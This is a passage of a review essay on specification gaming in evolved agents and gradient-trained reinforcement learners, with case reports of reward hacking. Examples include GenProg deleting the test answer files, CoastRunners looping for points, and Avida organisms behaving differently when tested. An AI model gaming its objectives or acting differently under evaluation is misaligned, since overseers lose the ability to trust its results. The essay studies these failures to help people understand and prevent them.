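# Specification gaming by evolved agents and by gradient-trained reinforcement learners

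## Specification gaming and the two ways of searching

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective a designer has set without achieving what the designer intended. It occurs when a computer searches automatically for whatever earns the highest score, and either the score or the simulated world allows a solution that nobody intended. This definition follows *Specification gaming*, an overview from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Specification gaming is also commonly called reward hacking, a term that Lehman (2019) used in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* for a search that maximizes its score in an unexpected way and misses the real goal. An exploit is one behaviour of this kind.

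Most recorded exploits come from evolutionary algorithms and gradient-trained reinforcement learning. Evolutionary algorithms score a population of candidates and build the next generation from the better ones. Gradient-trained reinforcement learning usually has a single agent act, then adjusts its parameters to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Practitioners of both describe exploits as routine. It is much less clear whether one method is more prone to exploits, or whether its practitioners just report them more often and set up their experiments differently. Answering that question has to start with how each method uses scores to change its agents.

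### Objective flaws and environment bugs

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated warehouse robot to put boxes on a shelf, and scores it by how often a sensor at the shelf's edge registers a box. The search produces a robot that slides one box back and forth past the sensor. This is an objective flaw, because the simulator works as designed but the score rewards the wrong thing. The engineer then scores the number of boxes on the shelf at the end, which is what she wanted. Now the search produces a robot that jams boxes against a corner at an angle where the collision code miscalculates and throws them up through the boards onto the shelf. This is an environment bug, because the score is right but the simulator permits something its designer did not intend. The term also covers faults in games, in hardware and in the test harness that grades a program.

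The two causes call for different repairs. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that correcting an objective flaw generally means revising what earns reward, while correcting a bug means fixing the environment or enforcing a rule that had been left implicit. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) independently drew the same distinction in evolutionary computation, including "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging" among the categories of anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

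The line between misspecified fitness and environment bugs is fuzzy, because the score and the environment together define the task. Dharna and colleagues discuss a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, where the hiding agents learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers fenced the plain and also penalized agents that left it, so the case fits either category. The older collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon that put every atom on the same point. They classify it as misspecified fitness, but it could also be called a bug in the physics model. They give the same classification to an evolved program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the test harness gave every candidate full marks. By the definitions above, that is an environment bug.

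Krakovna and colleagues go further and count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so that a simulator bug is one more false assumption by the designer. This seems right in principle, but the distinction is still worth keeping because it helps an engineer know where to look. It is a poor basis for fine-grained statistics, though, because two careful people could sort the same cases and disagree about how many were bugs.

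### How a score changes the agent

In most of these systems, the agent acts according to a policy, a function that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters and written θ. One attempt at the task is called an episode. By the end of an episode, the environment has produced a number that evolutionary researchers call fitness and reinforcement learning researchers call reward (or return, when they add it up over the episode).

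A genetic algorithm does the least with that number. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately plain version to evolve networks of more than four million weights that play Atari games. It begins with a population of networks, about a thousand in their runs. Each plays, and each receives a fitness. The highest-scoring few become parents. To fill the next generation, the algorithm repeatedly draws one of these parents at random, copies it, and adds a small random number to every weight:

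θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ′ is the child, ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. One place goes to an unaltered copy of the best network so far, a precaution called elitism. Many genetic algorithms also recombine the weights of two parents, but Such and colleagues left this out for simplicity. Selection depends only on rank, so a network that wins by a small margin and one that wins by a large margin have the same chance of being drawn as a parent once both are among the parents.

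An evolution strategy (ES) starts from one parameter list and makes many noisy copies of it. Instead of selecting survivors it moves the original toward the copies that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made the method popular for neural networks. The simplified update that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply to language models is

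θ(new) = θ + α · (1/n) · Σ Rᵢεᵢ

where n is the number of noisy copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy number i, Rᵢ is the score that the copy θ + σεᵢ earned, Σ adds up the products over all copies, and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Salimans and colleagues also divide by σ, which Qiu and colleagues absorb into α.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 2, with α = 0.1, and we test two copies, one with noise +1 and one with noise −1. If the first scores 3 and the second scores 1, the products are 3 and −1, their average is 1, and θ moves to 2.1. With a billion weights, the same calculation updates every weight at once. In practice, researchers rescale the scores first. Salimans and colleagues replace them with ranks so that one very high score cannot dominate the step. A related method, CMA-ES, also adapts the shape of the noise to sample more widely in directions that have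 led to higher scores.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning puts the randomness elsewhere. The weights stay fixed during an episode, and the policy gives a probability for each possible action, from which the program draws. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight affects a network's output, then shows which way to move the weights to make a given action more likely. The basic formula is

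∇J(θ) = E( R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) )

J(θ) is the expected total reward of the policy with weights θ, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest. τ is one episode, and R(τ) is its total reward. At step t, the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ; θ). E is the average over episodes played by the current policy, and Σₜ is the sum over the steps of each episode. The learner then moves θ by α∇J(θ). According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this step "increases the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns" and lowers that of the others.

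The update needs a baseline to discourage actions that earned less than average. If one action earned 3 and another earned 1, the formula without a baseline pushes both up, the first more strongly. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves +1 and −1, so the update encourages the first action and discourages the second. The expected gradient stays the same, and the estimate becomes less noisy. PPO, for years the default method, also limits how far one update can move the policy and usually adds a second network that predicts future reward. GRPO, common in training language models, drops the second network and compares each answer with a group of answers to the same prompt.

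People who train language models often penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many recent recipes for reasoning models omit this penalty.

### Where the families overlap

The line between evolutionary and gradient methods is blurry. Such and colleagues class evolution strategies (ES) with the gradient methods and present only their genetic algorithm as truly gradient-free. Salimans and colleagues compare the formulas for ES and policy gradients, both of which multiply the return by the gradient of the log-probability of whatever was sampled at random. The samples are actions in a policy gradient and weights in ES.

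In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, however, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) stress that ES maximizes the average score of the noisy copies around θ, not the score of θ itself. This could make it harder for ES to settle on an exploit that needs very exact weights. A result about ES therefore does not necessarily apply to genetic algorithms, even though both are called evolutionary.

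Hybrid systems make the division even less clear. Quality-diversity search is an evolutionary method that keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type instead of the best overall. Its best-known version, MAP-Elites, stores them in a grid. PPGA, one of the systems that Dharna and colleagues describe, searches for a wide range of walking gaits this way but improves them with policy gradients. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for faster versions of small, heavily used programs, in which a language model writes each new version. The developers train that model with GRPO, rewarding it for the speed-up over the parent program. If such a system exploited a faulty timer, it would be hard to tell whether the evolutionary search or the gradient training was responsible.

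What the families share matters more for the question of bugs. None of these methods normally differentiates through the simulator. A policy gradient does use calculus, but only on the policy. The derivation shows why. The probability of an episode is a product of three sorts of factor: the chance of the starting state, the chance that the policy picks each action, and the chance that the environment then moves to each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the terms that describe the environment vanish from the gradient. ES and genetic algorithms never had such terms to begin with. (Differentiable simulators do exist, and a method that used them could follow the slope of a physics error directly, but that is a different technique.)

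A bug therefore affects either kind of search only by raising the score. A noisy copy of the agent or a sampled run of actions first has to find the bug by chance. That episode then scores higher, and the update makes whatever produced the score more common. Genuine skill is reinforced in the same way, and the update doesn't distinguish between the two. If one method is more prone to specification gaming, the difference must come from which behaviours it tries, or from how strongly and lastingly a high score changes the agent.

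### What "more prone" could mean

Dharna and colleagues call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking objectives, but give no rate and no comparison group. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less susceptible. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, writing about evolution, judged that the most common surprise in their field was probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. All three claims could be true, since they don't measure the same thing.

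One optimizer can be called more prone to specification gaming than another if its runs are more likely to end in an exploit, given that an exploit exists and that both optimize the same score in the same environment with the same amount of computation. The first condition prevents an optimizer from looking bad because a researcher wrote careless objectives, and the others keep differences between laboratories out of the comparison.

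The most direct measure is the share of runs with different random seeds that end in the exploit. Estimating it takes more runs than researchers usually do. Such and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm five times on each Atari game, which is respectable for a performance benchmark. Suppose two methods get five runs each, and three of the ten runs end in an exploit. Even if the methods are equally prone to it, all three will come from the same method one time in six.

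Another measure is the number of evaluations (scored episodes) until the first exploit. This measures when an exploit is found, not whether it is adopted, since a policy-gradient learner may hit on a bug in one episode and never repeat it. Runs that never find the exploit have to be included as "not found within the evaluation limit", or the average will make the slower method look faster than it is.

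The gap between the proxy score and the true score measures how bad the outcome is. The proxy score is the number the optimizer maximizes, and the true score is a separate measure of what the designer wanted, which the optimizer has no access to. The warehouse robot with the sliding box might have a proxy score of 400 arrivals and a true score of one box on the shelf. The gap also reveals partial exploitation, where an agent does some of the job and inflates the proxy score for the rest, but calculating the gap requires a true score, which often nobody can specify.

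None of the three can be interpreted alone, because a weak optimizer exploits nothing. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, leaving the weaker one closer to the intended behaviour. A low exploit rate is evidence against a tendency to game the specification only if the same optimizer can also learn the task once the loophole is closed.

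It is hard to compare evolution and gradient-based reinforcement learning under equal conditions. In experiments by Salimans and colleagues, evolution strategies (ES) needed between three and ten times as much game data as A3C, a policy-gradient method, to match its final performance on most Atari games. This was partly offset by a roughly threefold saving in computation, because ES does not need backpropagation or a second network that predicts reward. Their one-hour ES runs took about as much computation as the published one-day runs of A3C. Which method looks more prone to specification gaming could therefore depend on whether the comparison equalizes episodes or computation. It is easier to give both methods the same reward function. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) does this with an evolutionary baseline that reuses the reward function of its reinforcement learning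 runs and replaces the gradient updates with population search. However, the baseline rewrites candidate strategies as text, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

The exploits available to an optimizer also depend on what it can change. Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures evolved their bodies along with their controllers, and Lehman recounts that some grew tall and scored by falling over. A learner that controls a fixed body cannot grow taller, however strong its tendency to exploit. In their work on ES, Lehman and colleagues removed this difference in a walking-robot experiment by giving ES, a genetic algorithm and a policy gradient the same simulated body and the same network of about 167,000 weights. However, they measured how well the trained networks withstood small changes to their weights, not how often they gamed the objective.

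## Case reports from evolutionary computation

The most famous exploits in evolutionary computation come from the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved animated creatures that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated world. Three different exploits appeared in this system, and Sims documented it in enough detail to show how he fixed them. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, describe the exploits themselves in their collection of anecdotes.

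### Sims's virtual creatures

Each creature consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints. A network of simple functions, such as sums, comparisons and oscillators, turned readings from touch, light and joint sensors into forces at the joints. One genetic description specified both the body and the network, so a mutation could lengthen a limb or change the timing of a movement.

Sims typically kept a population of 300 and tested each creature for about ten seconds of simulated time. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the remaining places. The number of offspring was proportional to fitness, so if a bug in the simulated physics made one survivor five times as fast as another, the faster one would leave about five times as many offspring. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues instead gives every parent the same chance of reproducing.

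For walking, Sims at first scored average speed over the ground during the ten seconds. He hoped the creatures would use limbs or move like snakes, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. A tall body starts with potential energy, which the fall converts into speed, and some creatures somersaulted, which kept them moving longer. The physics was correct, so the flaw was in the objective, which counted speed that the creatures' muscles had not produced.

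Sims kept speed as the score but changed the start of the test. The simulator first ran each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass reached a stable minimum height, and then began measuring speed. Tall creatures therefore fell over before scoring began.

The swimmers exposed a bug in Sims's physics simulator. Its first version advanced in small time steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors accumulated when motion was fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

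A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this can happen. Its energy should stay constant, but each step of Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 0.4% at every step. One that swings five times a second gains about 10%. Sims's creatures were more complicated than springs, but the example suggests why the exploit was easy to reach. Slightly faster twitching would have brought slightly more free energy, so selection could build up the behaviour gradually from ordinary swimming.

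The third exploit appeared when Sims selected for jumping. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air.

By the time Sims published, his simulator used a more accurate integration method that estimated its error and adjusted the time step to match. It also shortened a step whenever two parts would overlap by more than a small tolerance. With the faults fixed, evolution produced creatures that paddled, wriggled like water snakes, crawled and hopped.

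In the article that introduced the creatures, Sims explained the settling period briefly and did not describe the twitching or the clapping. He did warn that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. On his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also mentions a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat.

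The number of exploits in such a project depends partly on what its designer will accept. Sims counted any movement over land as walking, even when a creature rocked itself forward by wagging an appendage in the air. A designer who wanted a gait for a real robot might well have recorded the same behaviour as an exploit.

### Jumpers, soft robots and aircraft brakes

Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, later evolved creatures to jump as high as possible in a different simulator. His 2008 paper, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, proposes an algorithm that needed fewer fitness evaluations than a standard genetic algorithm on four fitness functions. The exploits were incidental to that work, and their details come from Lehman and colleagues.

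Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high. To rule this out, Krčah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground.

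In the next experiments, some creatures scored almost ten times better, and they were again extremely tall. Krčah watched them and saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The creature earned a very high score because the score depended on how high the block that had started lowest rose, and that block was the foot.

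The repair failed because it tied the score to one fixed block. Sims had also scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a pole-vaulter gains very little, because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air. Both of Krčah's exploits resulted from flaws in the objective, and he introduced the second flaw while trying to correct the first.

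Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a bug while evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator adjusted the time step to each robot, using shorter steps for robots with many cells because it treated them as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps for them. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed them upward, and the robots used the added energy to vibrate across the ground.

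The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The bug depended on the robot's body, because shedding cells made the simulator less accurate. A search that changed only the movements of a large, fixed body might never have found it.

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved only the software for a system that stops planes on the deck of a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but safely. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot.

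Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some programs braked so hard that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated zero stress and gave the most violent landing a perfect score.

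Sims's swimmers could plausibly gain a little speed by twitching slightly more, but with this exploit, slightly more braking force earns a worse score until the number overflows. A search that starts with gentle braking and improves in small steps would therefore move away from the bug. Feldt's population probably included some programs that braked very hard from the beginning, which would explain why perfect scores appeared so early. Whether an optimizer finds such a bug may depend more on how widely its first candidates are scattered than on how strongly it optimizes the score.

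### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. GenProg then creates variants of the code and measures each variant's fitness by the number of tests it passes.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in the right order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

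Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind. A programmer asked to repair a sorting routine is unlikely to submit one that throws the numbers away, so nobody thinks to test for it. Random changes to code easily produce such programs, since breaking a routine completely is much simpler than repairing it.

After several generations, many candidate programs suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was still plainly broken. The researchers inspected them by hand and traced all the perfect scores to one candidate, which had deleted the files containing the correct answers when it ran.

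The deletion gave the program no advantage over the rest of its generation, because its peers received full marks too. Selection had favoured Sims's toppling towers because they outscored their rivals, but here one random variant damaged an environment that the whole population shared. A list of exploits will naturally include both, but the deleted files are weaker evidence about evolutionary search, since the same accident could happen with any method that runs untested code and doesn't restore the files between trials.

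In all these projects, the researchers eventually obtained working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

In a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, an evolved neural network won matches of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses by exploiting a fault in its opponents' code. The game was played on an infinite board, and the network's outputs could specify squares at enormous distances. Evolution favoured networks that made such a move right away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. These wins counted under the tournament rules but had little to do with skill at the game.

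### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell evolved circuits in real hardware, which removed the simulator as a source of bugs. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without one. Bird and Layzell describe the experiment and its unexpected result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

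The search controlled a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in many different ways. For each candidate, a computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 samples of the output at intervals of 100 microseconds. The test thus lasted 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency of 25 kHz. If the average frequency f was above 60 Hz, the score was

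fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, k is a constant, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples, and f_target is 25 kHz. The last factor is largest when the circuit hits the target exactly, and the ratio f_min / f_max penalizes an unsteady frequency. A circuit at or below 60 Hz scored only a.

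Layzell rewarded amplitude as a compromise, giving credit for any output, even noise, to get the search started. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring is extremely unlikely to meet, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation had confirmed this. Layzell also foresaw that a circuit might take its signal from its surroundings, and he set the 60 Hz threshold to exclude the source he knew about, the hum of the mains supply, which is 50 Hz in Britain.

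Half of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits with high fitness scores showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency when connected to an oscilloscope. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the signals were apparently steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch with a very high resistance made the circuit sensitive enough to pick up the waves.

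The cause was partly a flawed objective, since the score rewarded noise and measured steadiness only over a very short time. The laboratory also contained a signal that Layzell had not taken into account, much as a simulator may contain an unknown bug. A longer sampling period might have excluded the radios, but Bird and Layzell were more interested in them as a discovery. They argue that a simulation could not have produced a new kind of sensor, because the experimenter must decide in advance which parts of the environment to simulate. The same argument applies to exploits, because although a simulator may add false physics, it leaves out most of the things in a real room that a search could use.

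Several other circuits depended on nearby equipment or on their particular transistors. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. One of these could be restarted with the iron on or off, but only by setting the switches in their original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and they stopped working without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could shift an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%.

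These circuits actually oscillated during the test, so they were closer to a success than the radios were. They would still have been useless to an engineer who wanted to manufacture them, because the score measured performance on one board in one room and the search did not select for circuits that would work elsewhere.

### The organisms that "played dead"

In the program Avida, short pieces of code called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete with one another. Avida usually has no separate fitness score, because organisms that replicate faster leave more descendants. It also gives organisms numbers as inputs, and runs their code faster if they perform certain operations on the numbers.

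Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to learn how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Improvements in replication speed would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent them. According to Lehman and colleagues, he had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

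Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. Ofria eventually realized that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but replicated quickly outside it.

Ofria's test would have detected and eliminated most mutations that increased the replication rate. Such a mutation could survive only if its benefit happened not to appear with the test's particular inputs. The test therefore selected for organisms that behaved differently during testing. Mutation and selection are enough to produce this behavior, although it sounds like deceit.

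Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. Organisms now performed the beneficial operations at random, only some of the time. One that performed an operation half the time had an even chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the operation in the normal environment. Since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, one lucky result could also protect an organism's unmutated descendants.

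The solution that finally worked was tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the running population and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This eliminated the separate test in which organisms could behave differently.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had a simpler problem of the same kind when they evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. They changed the poisonous foods every generation so that networks could not evolve with the answers built in. Some networks did very well with almost no connections, while ignoring most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The problem disappeared when the researchers randomized the order.

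Collections of exploits cite a 2001 article on high mutation rates, which Ofria co-wrote, as the source of his story, and Lehman and colleagues cite it as background to his research. However, its abstract describes a different experiment, which used 40 pairs of populations, with a fourfold higher mutation rate in one population of each pair. When evolved organisms from the paired populations competed, high mutation rates favoured those that replicated more slowly but tolerated mutations better. A better source for the story is Carl Zimmer's 2005 article in the magazine Discover, in which Ofria tells it himself and uses the phrase "play dead".

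The two versions differ slightly. In Discover, the organisms stop processing numbers when they recognize the test, whereas in Lehman and colleagues' account they stop replicating. Only the later version includes the random behaviour and the final repair. Neither gives the number of runs, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the search could change far more than an agent's movements. Sims, Krčah and Cheney evolved bodies, Layzell evolved wiring, and GenProg and Avida altered program code. This made more exploits possible. Feldt's aircraft brake case is the clearest exception, but his programs still found an exploit almost immediately.

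Many of the faults were also in software that researchers had written or adapted for their own experiments, such as Sims's physics code, the tests for the sorting program and Ofria's test environment. Home-made simulators were common in this field. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, Taylor and Massey (2001) list projects that followed Sims in evolving creatures, and at least two of the other teams had written their own physics engines. Taylor and Massey used a commercial engine, but they warn that such products also have deficiencies and pitfalls.

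Evolved agents can also exploit bugs in widely used engines. In the video game NERO, players train evolving robots and can put up walls for them to walk around. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. New and lightly tested simulators probably have more bugs, but none of these reports measures how much difference that makes.

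In these cases, the search also received a single number for each candidate, usually at the end of a short trial. The number did not show whether a creature had jumped or turned upside down, so researchers had to notice the difference in some other way. Krčah and Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good, and Ofria because a rate that should have stayed constant was rising. Layzell's radios went unnoticed until someone looked at their output on an oscilloscope.

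Less dramatic exploits could easily have gone unnoticed. In one geophysics project, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to infer underground rock structure from the echoes of controlled explosions. They were delighted with the high scores until a seismic data expert told them that nobody experienced in the field could accept the results. A fault that raised a score by 5% without making the behaviour look abnormal would probably have been published as progress.

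Case reports therefore show that evolutionary search can exploit many kinds of faults, but not how often it does so. Sims ran many separate evolutions, but there is no count of how many produced falling towers. Krčah's static towers appeared "occasionally" and the wall-climbing robots "consistently", but those words give no figures to compare. Even Bird and Layzell, who give the number of successful runs, write only that "some" circuits worked as radios. Such stories had mostly circulated informally, as Dharna and colleagues note, so the uneventful runs needed to calculate a rate are even harder to recover than the exploits.

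These accounts also do not include a gradient-trained learner using the same body, simulator and score, so we cannot tell from the falling towers whether Sims's genetic algorithm was especially prone to exploits or whether any competent optimizer would have made the creatures tall.

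## Case reports from gradient-trained reinforcement learning

The best-known exploits by gradient-trained agents appeared more than twenty years after Sims's creatures. Most date from 2016 to 2019, when researchers were extending deep reinforcement learning to complex video games and simulated robots. These systems are now outdated, but their developers often described the reward precisely enough to show why an exploit earned a high score.

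### Rewards that agents could collect again

Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a secluded lagoon with three targets and circled there, returning to them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

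Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward gives every state s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent for changes in that value:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state after the agent's action, and γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, a boat that returns to where it started gains no net reward, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners added reward on every lap without subtracting any.

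OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human players and adding a small amount of human feedback, but did not report a repaired version. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout of targets, or a course without a lagoon, would probably have prevented the circling. If so, whether an agent can exploit the scoring rule could depend on the course.

A similar loop appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark that uses battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit in a small army, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes a default reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle. Some enemies have shields that regrow when nobody attacks them. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the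 agents passed up chances to kill these enemies, waited for the shields to recover, and then damaged them again.

Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it immediately removes 150 points. Letting the shield regrow four times before killing the enemy raises the total to 350. If the reward also subtracted every point that regrew, the agents would earn 150 either way.

Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched this exploit, but do not explain how. The patch may not have removed the incentive completely. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter environment modelled on the benchmark, the StarCraft reward counts all the health and shield points that agents remove. The developers scaled it so that the total for a battle would be between 0 and 20, but regeneration can push it above 20.

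The benchmark has a separate true score, the share of battles won. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps to measure it in 32 test battles. An unfinished battle counts as a defeat, so agents that farmed shields until time ran out would have had a low win rate, but the win rate would not have exposed agents that farmed them for a while and then won.

Some flaws of this kind are easy to repair. In a 2024 project described by Dharna and colleagues, a developer named Whidden tried to get an agent to explore the world of Pokémon Red by rewarding it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent left its starting room but stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

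### The flipped brick

Researchers often use shaping because the agent learns nothing from the plain objective. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm never learned the full task, since random movements are very unlikely to produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it.

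A robot arm trained to stack bricks failed in several ways while its rewards were being designed. Sometimes it learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Sometimes it would not stack the brick at all, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. It also learned to flip the brick over.

The flip exploited the test for grasping. Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The arm could therefore earn the reward by flipping the brick, which is much easier than lifting it.

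Krakovna and colleagues present the height of the brick's bottom face as the reward for the whole stacking task. In the original paper, by Popov and colleagues, it belonged to the grasping component of the reward, and flipping the brick was one of several faults they found while tuning the reward. Their final trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

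The team also found a way to avoid intermediate rewards. A previously trained controller performed part of the task, and the learner took over from wherever it stopped. Because many episodes now began close to success, the learner needed a reward only for the finished stack. Sims had likewise changed how his walking test began while keeping the same scoring method.

This learner's repeated use of stored experience could matter for exploits in general. It used a version of DDPG, which trains a second network to predict future reward and then adjusts the policy to raise that prediction. Popov and colleagues tried up to 40 updates from stored experience for each simulator step, and with more updates the arm generally needed less experience. A single accidental flip could therefore influence the policy many times, although they did not measure whether this made exploits more common.

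### Help from the environment

The StarCraft agents also found a bug in their environment. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running outside the area where the training software controlled them. There, StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent fighter, took back control.

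The score was reasonable here, since the team wanted its army to win. The fault was in the connection between the training software and the game, and the developers fixed it so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. The published benchmark also removes a milder form of help. StarCraft units normally fight back on their own when attacked while idle, so the developers gave the agents modified copies that do not.

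The researchers had to look at the behaviour to find this exploit, because the built-in AI was winning real battles and the win rate would not have revealed it.

The order of events is unclear. Dharna and colleagues describe the escape as happening after the developers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster places it in the first experiments, which he says used no reward shaping. If he is right, better shaping could not have prevented it.

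OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found more exploits than any other agents in these reports. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained them with PPO in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Popov and colleagues had also used (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the boxes and ramps around them. They lost 10 for going too far outside the play area, a penalty the team had added after hiders ran away across the endless plain.

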